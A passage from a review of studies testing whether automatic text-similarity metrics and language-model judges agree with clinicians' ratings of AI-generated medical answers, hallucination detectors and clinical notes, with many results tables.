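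For each question, a model produced five answers. The measure adds up how improbable each word was under the model, with more weight on words whose removal changes the meaning of the answer, and it treats answers that agree with the others as more reliable. No clinician marked the answers; the team labelled the model's single most likely answer correct if its ROUGE-L exceeded 0.5. In a separate analysis, they applied the same cut-off to a similarity score from a neural network that compares the meaning of two sentences.

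They tested the measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new measure averaged 0.66 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.62 with sentence-similarity labels, compared with 0.64 and 0.60 for the best earlier method. These gains are small and depend on labels that may be wrong for many answers.

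The study's results on COVID-19 questions show how much the labels matter. This is the share of answers that count as correct for two of the models:

| Rule for a correct answer | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 51.7% | 17.8% |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 39.0% | 8.5% |
| Sentence similarity above 0.5 | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| Sentence similarity above 0.7 | 10.6% | 12.7% |

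Llama 2 is three to five times as accurate as Mistral when measured by ROUGE-L, but Mistral is slightly ahead when measured by sentence similarity. Mistral's accuracy on the same answers ranges from 8.5% to 30.2% depending on how they are scored, and the table doesn't show which figure is closest to the truth.

Wang and colleagues also used their uncertainty measure to improve accuracy, by replacing the model's usual answer with the least uncertain of five sampled answers. Mistral's accuracy rose from 17.8% to 62.3% when judged by ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3, but only from 30.2% to 34.2% when judged by sentence similarity with a cut-off of 0.5. Length may explain much of the difference. The word-level version of the measure is a sum over words, so longer answers tend to have higher totals, and picking the lowest total favours short answers. Short answers do better on ROUGE-L when the references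 are short, whether or not they are more accurate.

Long references caused the opposite problem. Some models had no answers above the cut-off on certain question sets, and the team left these cases out of the ROUGE-L comparison, which kept 30 of the 35 combinations of model and question set. Among those 30, AUROCs for the same model and questions can be as low as 0.23 and as high as 0.98, probably because only a handful of answers counted as correct.

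### Hallucination detectors with different labels

*The Illusion of Progress* measured how such labels had affected research on hallucination detection. It tested several published detectors against labels from the usual ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3, then against labels that a language-model judge, GPT-4o mini, gave the same answers.

The detectors work in different ways. Perplexity is a measure of how improbable a model found its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ, and Eigenscore does something similar with the model's internal representations. The team added eRank, which measures how varied those representations are, and a trivial detector that just uses the length of the answer. The table gives the AUROC of each, averaged over three sets of questions, for answers to a plain instruction without examples:

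| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE-L labels, word count alone beats every detector in the table for both models, as one would expect if the labels depend on length. A long answer tends to score below 0.3 whether or not it is right, so any detector that gives long answers a high number appears to catch errors. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and it lost much of its apparent skill when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L's. Semantic entropy, which had ranked below Eigenscore with ROUGE-L labels,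 lost less and overtook it on both models.

Among the published detectors, perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open had the largest drop. Its AUROC fell from 0.852, a good score, to 0.584, which is only a little better than chance. The paper calls this a fall of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower value. Relative to the original AUROC, the fall is 31%.

A repetition experiment supports this explanation. The team duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. With ROUGE-L labels, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four rounds of repetition.

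The judge's labels can also be wrong, so the team compared both kinds of label with the verdicts of three human annotators on 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. Both methods flagged 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong, but the annotators agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's flags, compared with 74% of the judge's. The team deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample.

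Few wrong answers passed the cut-off in this test, and most of the errors were correct answers that failed it. This is probably because the reference in a trivia question is often just a name or a date, and a wrong name shares no words with it. The paper gives one exception, in which the answer "23 episodes" scores a ROUGE-L of 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes". Wrong answers should pass more often when the references are full sentences, as in the *Cryptosporidium* example.

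The paper's data come from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD, which contain general-knowledge questions rather than medical ones. It is therefore unclear whether medical detectors would lose as much, though the COVID-19 results of Wang and colleagues suggest that their labels were just as sensitive to wording.

The raw ROUGE-L scores held more information than the labels made from them. When the team compared the scores with the judge's verdicts without using a cut-off, ROUGE-L ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 88% of the time for Llama and 83% for Mistral, better than BLEU or BERTScore. A study that must use a cut-off could therefore choose it using a random sample of answers that clinicians have marked, and estimate a and b separately for each model. A cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5 taken from an earlier paper on trivia is not based on clinicians' marks and comes without estimates of a and b for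 the models being studied.

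## Medical questions: agreement between overlap scores and clinicians

Several studies have compared overlap scores with expert ratings of real answers to medical questions. On single answers the agreement is weak, with correlations mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. Agreement tends to be better when researchers average the scores over many questions and rank whole models, but the ranking is least reliable for models of similar quality, which is when developers most need it.

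### English answers in MORQA

Yim and colleagues built MORQA to measure how well automatic scores agree with experts. It contains 16,041 expert judgments of answers in English and Chinese. The English part has three sets of questions: DermaVQA (patients' questions with photographs of skin problems), WoundcareVQA (patients' questions with photographs of wounds) and LiveQA (health questions the public sent to US government websites).

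GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat answered the skin and wound questions. Two dermatologists rated the skin answers, and two doctors from general surgery and emergency medicine rated the wound answers. They scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The raters had the reference answers but did not have to follow them. The LiveQA answers and ratings come from a 2017 contest, so the answers predate large language models.

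The team compared each metric with the raters' marks for overall quality. They calculated three correlations (Kendall, Pearson and Spearman) and took the average:

| Score | DermaVQA | LiveQA | WoundcareVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| BLEU (a variant for several references) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore (best-matching reference) | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
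| Best language-model judge | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

The best judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro on the first two sets and DeepSeek-V3 on the third. By Pearson correlation alone, ROUGE-L accounts for about 2% to 5% of the variation in the doctors' marks, and the best judge for 16% to 18%. The judges are clearly better than ROUGE-L but still far from matching the doctors' marks. Without a figure for how well the doctors agreed with each other, it is hard to say how much higher a correlation could go. On LiveQA, BERTScore did almost as well as the best judge.

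For each pair of models, the team also checked whether each metric picked the same winner as the doctors, with ties allowed. ROUGE-L matched the doctors in 49%, 25% and 44% of comparisons on the three sets, and Gemini in 62%, 64% and 64%. Part of this gap may come from the tie rule, which treated two similarity scores as equal if they differed by less than 0.05. BERTScore values often lie close together, which would explain why it matched the doctors in only 29% of comparisons on LiveQA despite its good correlation there.

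### When the raters use the reference too

One could object that the English raters and the metrics were doing different jobs. The doctors judged quality by their own standards, whereas ROUGE only measures resemblance to a reference. The Chinese part of MORQA comes closer to a like-for-like test, because its single rater marked how factually consistent each answer was with the references. This rater had a Chinese medical degree but no residency training and was not in practice. These are the average correlations, where MedDialog is a set of online conversations between patients and doctors:

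| Score | DermaVQA | MedDialog | WoundcareVQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| BLEU (a variant for several references) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore (best-matching reference) | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Best language-model judge | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

On the skin questions, ROUGE-2 did as well as the best judge, and on MedDialog it was 0.01 behind. This is the best result for an overlap score in MORQA. Yim and colleagues suggest that the simpler metrics did well on these two sets because the answers are shorter, but they were referring to BERTScore and BLEURT, not ROUGE-2.

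The explanation seems plausible for ROUGE-2 as well. One of the reference answers in DermaVQA is just "考虑：跖疣", meaning "consider plantar wart". When a reference answer has so little other text, a metric that matches words mostly matches the diagnosis.

The team's ROUGE settings, which split Chinese text into single characters, probably helped too. With these settings, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent characters, and many Chinese words, including 跖疣, have exactly two. Single characters are much less specific. For instance, the Chinese names of *Cryptosporidium* and *Giardia* share one character but no adjacent pair, so naming the wrong parasite gets some credit on ROUGE-1 and none on ROUGE-2.

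Overlap scores don't always agree with a rater's marks, even when the rater judges answers against the references. The same rater marked the wound answers by the same criterion, and ROUGE-L did not correlate with those marks.

Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation*, tested ROUGE on a task that should suit it even better. They used answers from their own systems' 2021 and 2022 entries to BioASQ, an annual biomedical question-answering contest. The contest's assessors scored each answer from 1 to 5 on four criteria. ROUGE is meant to measure something close to two of these, precision (how much of the answer's information is in the known answers) and recall (how much of the known answers' information is in the answer).

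| Score | Precision | Recall | Readability | Repetition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The figures are Spearman correlations, averaged over batches of about 100 answers. ROUGE agrees only moderately with people even on how much information two texts share, because it counts words and the assessors counted facts. All the answers came from systems in the middle or upper range of the contest, and correlations are usually lower when answers are similar in quality, so ROUGE might do better on a more varied set. GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt did no better than ROUGE, but fine-tuning it on the assessors' past scores raised its correlation for precision to 0.54.

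### Clinicians' answers scored against each other

MORQA also shows how good answers written by clinicians score. In the test of wound answers mentioned earlier, Yim and colleagues scored one clinician's answer against two others, and GPT-4o's answers against all three. They based the human ratings of the clinicians' answers on how often an annotator accepted answers written by other clinicians.

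| Measure | Clinician, English | GPT-4o, English | Clinician, Chinese | GPT-4o, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| BLEU | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.86 | 0.975 | 0.66 |

In English, experts accepted 97.5% of the clinicians' answers, and those answers had an average ROUGE-L of only 0.44. GPT-4o's answers had a slightly higher ROUGE-L but a lower expert score, 0.86. That score seems to be an average of marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 (160.5 points from 186 ratings fits exactly), so it is not quite a percentage of accepted answers.

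A model that answered as well as these clinicians, and varied its wording as much as they do, would score about 0.44, so the practical ceiling for a reference-based score is well below 1. To get much closer to 1, a model would have to predict a particular clinician's wording, which has no medical value. A ROUGE-L of 0.45 on these questions does not mean that 45% of the content is right, and a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 need not mean that the answers improved.

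Replacing one clinician's answer with another's acceptable answer lowers ROUGE-L by 0.56, while putting one wrong drug name in a copied 50-word reference lowers it by only 0.02. The cut-offs from the previous section look even worse here, since the average clinician's answer would score below a cut-off of 0.5 in English and 0.3 in Chinese.

Dividing a model's score by the clinicians' score to put it on a human scale would make GPT-4o slightly better than a clinician in English and more than twice as good in Chinese, and the experts' marks contradict both results. The comparison slightly favors GPT-4o, which had three references to match instead of two, because a third reference can raise a best-match score but never lower it. This could easily account for the gap of 0.01 in English, but probably not for the gap of 0.27 in Chinese. The experts' marks for GPT-4o in Chinese measure consistency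 with the references, which is a stricter test than whether a colleague finds an answer acceptable.

A held-out clinician's answer is still a useful baseline because it shows what counts as a good score on a particular test set. But it requires at least two reference answers per question, and most medical test sets have only one.

### Rare diseases: single answers and model averages

MORQA's ratings may be noisy, which would lower every correlation. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) had much more consistent ratings in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*. They had seven language models answer 25 common questions about complex lymphatic anomalies, a group of four rare diseases of the lymphatic system. Three specialists in these diseases rated the accuracy of all 175 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

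The intraclass correlation between the specialists was 0.852. Under the measurement error model in the first section, a perfect metric could then correlate at about 0.97 with the average of the three ratings. Noise in the ratings therefore explains very little of the low correlations that follow.

The specialists rated GPT-4's answers highest, with an average of 4.77. The team used these answers as the references instead of writing its own, and tested the metrics on the other 150 answers. The overlap scores in this study therefore measure how closely an answer resembles GPT-4's, including in style and length.

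*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives formulas for the answer-level and system-level agreement introduced in the first section. Let X be the metric's scores and Y the human ratings, for m models and n questions, and let C be a correlation such as Spearman's:

- answer-level: (1/n) × the sum over questions i of C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ)
- system-level: C(X̄, Ȳ)

Here Xᵢ and Yᵢ contain the scores of the m answers to question i, and X̄ and Ȳ contain each model's averages. Many medical studies use a third method, pooling all the answers and calculating one correlation, as Zhao and colleagues did for their 150 answers. This pooled correlation also counts as answer-level agreement, though it mixes differences between answers with differences between questions.

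The left column below gives their results. The right column gives the Spearman correlation across the six remaining models, calculated from the averages that the paper reports for each model:

| Score | 150 single answers | Averages of six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METEOR | 0.240 | 0.26 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.325 | 0.64 |
| BLEU | 0.361 | 0.55 |
| BERTScore | 0.406 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.758 | 0.94 |

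GPT-4 had an advantage as a judge because it compared the candidates with its own answers. But its correlation was still above 0.65 without a reference, so the advantage explains only part of its lead.

Every metric except METEOR agrees with the specialists much better on model averages than on single answers. With six models, though, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and only the judge's does. The metrics also misrank some models badly. Llama 3.2 3B ties for second place on ROUGE-L, but the specialists put it fifth. Gemma 2 comes last on all four similarity metrics, while the specialists put it fourth, practically level with Llama (2.95 against 2.93).

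The models differ little on the similarity metrics. Four of the six have a ROUGE-L between 0.21 and 0.23, while their average ratings range from 2.93 to 3.53. All six have a BERTScore between 0.84 and 0.88.

### Ranking many models

A larger study gives a better estimate of system-level agreement. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) used 100 cases in which a patient or relative asked about a hospital stay. Twenty-eight AI systems answered each question from an excerpt of the clinical notes. Three medical students graded each of the 2,800 answers on whether it answered the question, used the evidence in the notes, and used general medical knowledge. The students often disagreed (kappa was 0.35 for the first criterion), but averaging over 100 cases removes much of this noise.

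With clinicians' answers as the reference, Kendall's tau between each metric's ranking of the systems and the students' ranking on the first criterion was 0.56 for BERTScore and 0.44 for ROUGE-1. Ignoring ties, this means BERTScore put 78% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the students did, and ROUGE-1 put 72%. That is accurate enough to narrow down a long list of systems, but not to choose between the last two.

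The result depended heavily on the reference. The team also tried one that took less work to make, joining the relevant sentences of the notes to the patient's question. With this reference, BLEU's tau was −0.39, so systems that BLEU ranked higher tended to answer the question worse. A system that copies from the notes resembles them closely but may never answer the question. On the second criterion, the use of evidence, the same BLEU scores had a tau of 0.31 to 0.44, because copying from the notes counts as using them.

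The study includes a real example similar to the invented *Giardia* sentence. A woman asked whether her 88-year-old mother had needed the antibiotics she got in hospital. The clinician wrote that the patient "was given antibiotics during her hospital stay because" of a lung infection. One system's answer included the same eight words but added that no information was available about whether the drugs were necessary. The students gave this answer their worst rating for answering the question.

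Overlap scores agreed better with human judgments in two other studies. In *CUS-QA* (2025), which covers general questions about local knowledge, BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated above 0.85 with human judgments across systems, but less strongly on single answers. *Are AI tutors ready for the TCM classroom?*, on exam questions in traditional Chinese medicine, found that BLEU and ROUGE-L sorted models into tiers that were "highly consistent" with expert scoring. The best models there had a BLEU above 0.65, compared with 0.11 when MORQA's Chinese clinicians were scored against each other. The standard textbook wording of exam answers may explain both the high scores and the good agreement, because it leaves fewer correct ways to phrase an answer.

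### Models of similar quality

A high system-level correlation may only show that a metric can separate very good models from very bad ones. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic metrics, cites earlier research in which word-overlap metrics identified poor systems fairly well but did not reliably separate medium systems from good ones. In that research, correlations also fell when researchers looked only at the top systems.

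The Arabic data in *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) show the same pattern. Eighteen models gave short Arabic answers to 100 medical questions. Two final-year medical students marked each of the 1,800 answers correct or incorrect, except for 54 that matched the reference exactly and were automatically counted as correct. The team considered word-overlap scores unsuitable for Arabic because Arabic words change form a great deal, and tested BERTScore instead. Across the 18 models, BERTScore's Spearman correlation with the students' marks was 0.715, compared with 0.982 for a language-model judge, GPT-5.2.

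The 0.715 looks good beside BERTScore's correlations on single answers, which were 0.22 to 0.41 in English MORQA and 0.406 in the rare-disease study. But the models in the Arabic study differ enormously, with 6.5% to 87.5% of their answers correct. If the four best and the three worst are left out, 11 models remain, with 28% to 58.5% correct. Their BERTScores and marks have a Spearman correlation of only 0.13. Here are four of the 18 models:

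| Model | BERTScore | Correct according to the students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 87.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 61.2 | 50.0% |
| Meditron 3 70B | 53.3 | 51.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.2 | 6.5% |

Mistral Small has a higher BERTScore than Claude, although the students rated Claude best. Meditron and Mistral 7B differ by about one point on BERTScore but by more than 44 points in accuracy.

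### Versions of one system

Developers often use these metrics to compare versions of the same system. The metrics should work best here, because writing style varies less between versions of a system than between different models. Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this in *Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models*. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, 20 questions about treating hepatitis C in six set-ups, which gave it increasing help with the European treatment guideline. The model answered each question five times per set-up. Two liver specialists marked the 600 answers as fully accurate or not, without knowing which set-up had produced them, and disagreed on only 5%. One of them had written the reference answers, which the other approved.

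| Set-up | Accurate | ROUGE-L | BLEU | METEOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 43% | 0.201 | 0.025 | 0.308 |
| With the guideline as raw text | 67% | 0.334 | 0.095 | 0.417 |
| Text cleaned, tables as data files | 78% | 0.347 | 0.111 | 0.429 |
| Text restructured, tables as lists | 90% | 0.336 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| With instructions for reading the guideline | 99% | 0.345 | 0.140 | 0.428 |
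| With 54 example questions and answers | 99% | 0.359 | 0.124 | 0.421 |

All three scores rose sharply when the model first received the guideline, but after that they barely tracked accuracy. Between the second and fifth rows, the share of inaccurate answers fell from 33% to 1%, but ROUGE-L rose by only 0.011. Between the third and fourth rows, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, but all three scores fell.

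The first jump may come as much from vocabulary as from accuracy. Once the model had the guideline, it could use the guideline's terms, which the specialist's references probably used too. The later set-ups mostly corrected facts, such as drug interactions the model had misread from a table, and correcting a drug name changes only a word or two.

Kresevic and colleagues found no clear correlation between similarity and accuracy among the set-ups that used the guideline. This slightly understates BLEU's performance, since it puts all six set-ups in nearly the right order (Spearman correlation 0.93, against 0.78 for ROUGE-L and 0.52 for METEOR). But the differences in BLEU between set-ups are small compared with the spread between answers (standard deviation about 0.1). A developer who saw only the similarity scores would have learned that adding the guideline helped, but might have stopped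 improving the system while a third of its answers were still inaccurate.

The Arabic study has a case in which the score moved in the wrong direction. The team fine-tuned several versions of Mistral Small on multiple-choice questions, each time adjusting a different range of the model's layers. They then tested the versions on short answers and on the doctor's final reply in clinical dialogues, with GPT-5.2 as judge:

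| Version | Short answers, BERTScore | Short answers, correct | Dialogues, BERTScore | Dialogues, correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 60.0 | 30.1% | 58.4 | 44.0% |
| Layers 24 to 40 fine-tuned | 52.6 | 38.1% | 48.3 | 76.0% |

The fine-tuned version gave more correct answers on both tasks but had a much lower BERTScore on both. The team noticed that the fine-tuned models' dialogue replies were short and often mixed English with Arabic, which would make them less similar to the doctors' Arabic references even when they were medically correct. The accuracy figures come from the judge, not from clinicians, and the team had checked the judge against the medical students only on short answers. Even so, a developer choosing between the two versions by BERTScore would probably have kept the worse one.

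## Clinical notes and summaries: agreement between the scores and clinicians

Similarity scores have agreed with clinicians better on clinical notes than on answers to medical questions. But most of this evidence comes from language models that are now obsolete, and the agreement depends heavily on the reference note. In several studies of newer models, one system has better similarity scores while another gets better grades on the other measures.

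### Levenshtein distance and correction time

The best evidence for Levenshtein distance comes from a 2022 study by Moramarco and colleagues, which used the 57 mock consultations in PriMock57. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and ten versions of BART, a language model that predates ChatGPT, wrote notes from the transcripts. The team had fine-tuned these versions on up to 130,000 real consultations.

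Five GPs listened to each consultation and took notes. Each GP then corrected the same five notes on the consultation, four written by the models and one by the doctor who had held it. The team did not tell the GPs that a doctor had written one of the notes. Software timed each correction, and the GPs listed the incorrect statements and omissions they found. The work took each GP about 30 hours and produced 1,425 corrected notes.

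The team then calculated the Spearman correlation between correction time and 18 automatic metrics, using three different references. The table shows six of the metrics, with the sign reversed for the similarity scores, because a higher similarity should mean less time:

| Score | Consulting doctor's note | GP's own notes | Corrected note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.547 | 0.453 | 0.780 |
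| BERTScore | 0.497 | 0.340 | 0.688 |
| METEOR | 0.415 | 0.203 | 0.667 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.384 | 0.285 | 0.646 |
| BLEU | 0.382 | 0.098 | 0.642 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.334 | 0.160 | 0.627 |

Levenshtein distance ranked first among the metrics, whichever note was used as the reference. The number of sentences in a note had a correlation of 0.413 with correction time, which the team considered the minimum for a useful metric. With the consulting doctor's note as the reference, only Levenshtein distance, BERTScore and METEOR exceeded this minimum, METEOR by just 0.002, while ROUGE and BLEU fell below it.

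Moramarco and colleagues suggest that Levenshtein distance did well because, like correction time, it measures the work of turning a draft into an acceptable note.

Note length probably matters too. The study seems to have used the raw Levenshtein distance, which is higher for a long note with a tenth of its text wrong than for a short note with the same proportion wrong. The long note also takes longer to correct. Word error rate divides by length, and its correlation was only 0.239. Normalised Levenshtein similarity also divides by length, so the figure of 0.547 may not apply to it.

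### How far the result holds

The correlation of 0.547 was calculated from 285 notes. If the notes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.46 to 0.62. Notes on the same consultation are not independent, so the real interval is wider, and the lead over BERTScore could be due to chance.

The consulting doctor's note was also one of the five notes that the team scored. The paper's description suggests that the correlation includes this note, in which case one candidate in five was identical to the reference and got a perfect score on every metric. Doctors' notes took less time to correct (97 seconds on average, against 136 for the models' notes), so including them probably raises every correlation in the first column.

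The highest figure, 0.780, is the least useful. The corrected note is the draft after a GP's edits, so its distance from the draft is roughly the amount of text the GP changed. The correlation therefore shows that GPs who changed more text took longer. A developer can't use it to predict how long a draft will take to correct, because the reference doesn't exist until a GP has corrected the draft. ROUGE-L also rises, from 0.384 to 0.646, and the team concluded that all the metrics depend heavily on the surface form of the text.

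Levenshtein distance also loses its lead when the criterion is the number of errors. These are the correlations with the GPs' error counts, where each score is the average over the three references:

| Score | Incorrect statements | Omissions | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.566 | 0.531 | 0.650 |
| Word information lost | 0.578 | 0.668 | 0.747 |
| ROUGE-4 | 0.581 | 0.661 | 0.745 |
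| BERTScore | 0.530 | 0.645 | 0.710 |
| BLEU | 0.447 | 0.685 | 0.698 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.479 | 0.610 | 0.661 |

Levenshtein distance again ranks first for both kinds of error combined, at 0.760 against 0.744 for BERTScore, when the score is the best match of the three references instead of their average. This lead is too small and depends too much on the method to settle which metric is better. All these figures also include the corrected note as a reference, which makes them higher than a developer could expect in practice.

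The GPs did not agree closely. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.54 for correction times, 0.54 for incorrect statements and 0.37 for omissions. Some GPs wanted a thorough record and others only the most important facts. But averaging over five GPs removes much of this noise. If alpha is roughly the correlation between two GPs, the measurement error model from the first section gives a maximum correlation of about 0.92 for correction time. The GPs' disagreement therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 0.547 and a perfect correlation.

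The GPs found an average of 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in each doctor's note used as a reference. One doctor wrote that the patient's wife and children had been vomiting, when the patient had mentioned only one child. A draft that correctly mentioned one child would have been less similar to the reference.

The biggest limitation today is that the models are old. The GPs' comments on the models' notes mentioned repetition 93 times and contradictions 25 times, and one note contained the phrase "No recent unwell with diarrhoea". A GP has to change a lot of text to repair notes like these, so edit distance can identify them. Current models write much more fluently, and their remaining errors may be single wrong or missing details that take few edits to fix. The correlation might not be as high for their notes.

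### Correction time as a measure of quality

The same research group measured correction time in *A Preliminary Study on Evaluating Consultation Notes With Post-Editing* (2021). Clinicians listened to mock consultations and corrected three generated notes for each. Correcting a note was faster than writing one from scratch, though the 2022 paper adds that it may take more mental effort.

Correction time measures the work of fixing a draft in units that a hospital can use, and it requires no rating scale. But it does not measure how dangerous the draft is. In the 2022 study, it had a correlation of 0.78 with the number of omissions but only 0.60 with the number of incorrect statements, probably because typing in a missing fact takes longer than deleting or changing a wrong one. Under the instructions given to the GPs, confusing a 3-day history of diarrhoea with a 13-day one is a critical error,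 although correcting it takes one single-character edit, while omitting "Lives with wife and children." is not critical, although adding it takes 29.

A short correction time can also mean that the clinician missed something. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, tested an assistant built on Llama 3 8B at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited the assistant's drafts for the same cases, in a different order. The median time fell from 69.5 to 32.0 seconds, though familiarity with the cases probably accounts for some of the time saved.

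Three other physicians rated the notes without knowing how each was written. For correctness, the unedited drafts scored 4.45 out of 5, the edited notes 4.38 and the handwritten notes 4.20. The raters agreed only modestly on correctness (intraclass correlation 0.39), and each saw the same draft six times. When the team counted only the first rating of each case, the differences in correctness were no longer significant.

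The average ROUGE-L between draft and edited note was 0.83, so the physicians changed little. The short correction times and good ratings also suggest that the drafts were good. But one draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received, and the least experienced of the six physicians left this error in the note.

The amount of editing also depends on the physician. For five of the six physicians, the edited note was closer to the draft than to the physician's own handwritten note. For the sixth, the ROUGE-L was 0.54 with the draft and 0.59 with the handwritten note. This physician seems to have rewritten the drafts in a personal style, which would make the drafts look worse than they were. The amount of editing was also an imperfect guide to quality in the hospital-course study, where the texts that needed less editing contained slightly more confabulations, according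 to Small and colleagues.

### More metrics and more kinds of note

Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, tested 21 metrics on seven sets of notes and summaries generated by BART and other models of its generation. For three of the sets, annotators with a medical background counted each text's correct, wrong, invented and missing facts. From these counts, the team calculated a hallucination rate, which is the share of the model's facts that are invented, and a factual F1, which combines the share of the model's facts that are correct with the share of the reference's facts that the model got right.

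The three datasets are MTS-Dialog (400 short note sections), MEDIQA-RRS (182 radiology report conclusions) and Consult-Facts (54 full notes of about 200 words). Each cell below gives a metric's Pearson correlation with factual F1, then with the hallucination rate. A good metric would have a strongly positive first figure and a strongly negative second one.

| Score | MTS-Dialog | MEDIQA-RRS | Consult-Facts |
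| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.57 / −0.22 | 0.79 / −0.39 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.38 / −0.08 | 0.44 / −0.29 | 0.78 / −0.56 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.45 / −0.08 | 0.38 / −0.30 | 0.74 / −0.49 |
| MedBARTScore | 0.24 / −0.46 | 0.13 / −0.28 | 0.51 / −0.67 |

MedBARTScore, one of the team's own metrics, measures the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other, with extra weight on medical terms.

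ROUGE did much better on the full notes than on the short texts. Ben Abacha and colleagues partly attribute its good results on this collection to the references, which began as drafts by summarisation models and so were likely to share wording with the notes being scored. The GP study saw a similar jump when the corrected note became the reference. Hospitals that use corrected drafts as references, as the ambient-listening pilot did, are likely to get similarly inflated scores.

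On MTS-Dialog, ROUGE-1 recall correlates fairly well with correct facts but not at all with invented ones, because recall does not fall when a note adds a false sentence. MedBARTScore shows the opposite pattern. A developer who used only one of these metrics would miss either many omissions or many inventions.

In the other four sets, about 9,200 note sections in total, annotators marked invented and missing phrases instead of counting facts. ROUGE-L correlated weakly to moderately with the number of invented phrases, from −0.11 for test results to −0.38 for the doctor's assessment.

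These results may slightly overstate how well all the metrics perform, because the team chose the 21 from more than 50 candidates partly by their correlations on some of the same data. Levenshtein distance was not one of the 21, so the results can't confirm or contradict its lead in the GP study.

### Generated diagnoses

Scores agreed with clinicians far less on lists of diagnoses. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo parts of 186 hospital progress notes and asked for the likely diagnoses. The reference was the list of diagnoses in the physician's plan. Physicians and other medical professionals judged whether each of the 768 generated diagnoses was plausible and specific, and whether any were missing.

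ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation of 0.113 with these ratings. The best of the ten metrics, at 0.185, was a version of BERTScore that uses SapBERT, a model trained on a large medical vocabulary. None of the ten was significantly better than ROUGE-L, and four had negative correlations, including ClinicalBLEURT, which Ben Abacha's team had trained on clinical notes for this kind of work. The 95% interval for ROUGE-L's Pearson correlation runs from −0.03 to 0.26, so the true value could be zero.

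The low figures may be due more to the references than to wording. Raters could give credit for a plausible diagnosis that the physician had not listed, but no metric that compares the answer with the physician's list would do so. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the problem with the references would be the same for a newer model.

### Summaries of medical evidence

For summaries of research, similarity scores disagreed with human ratings even when people judged the same thing as the metrics. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) examined six systems from a 2022 contest in summarising the results of several medical studies together. The reference summaries were the authors' conclusions from Cochrane's systematic reviews of treatments. All six systems were fine-tuned models from before ChatGPT.

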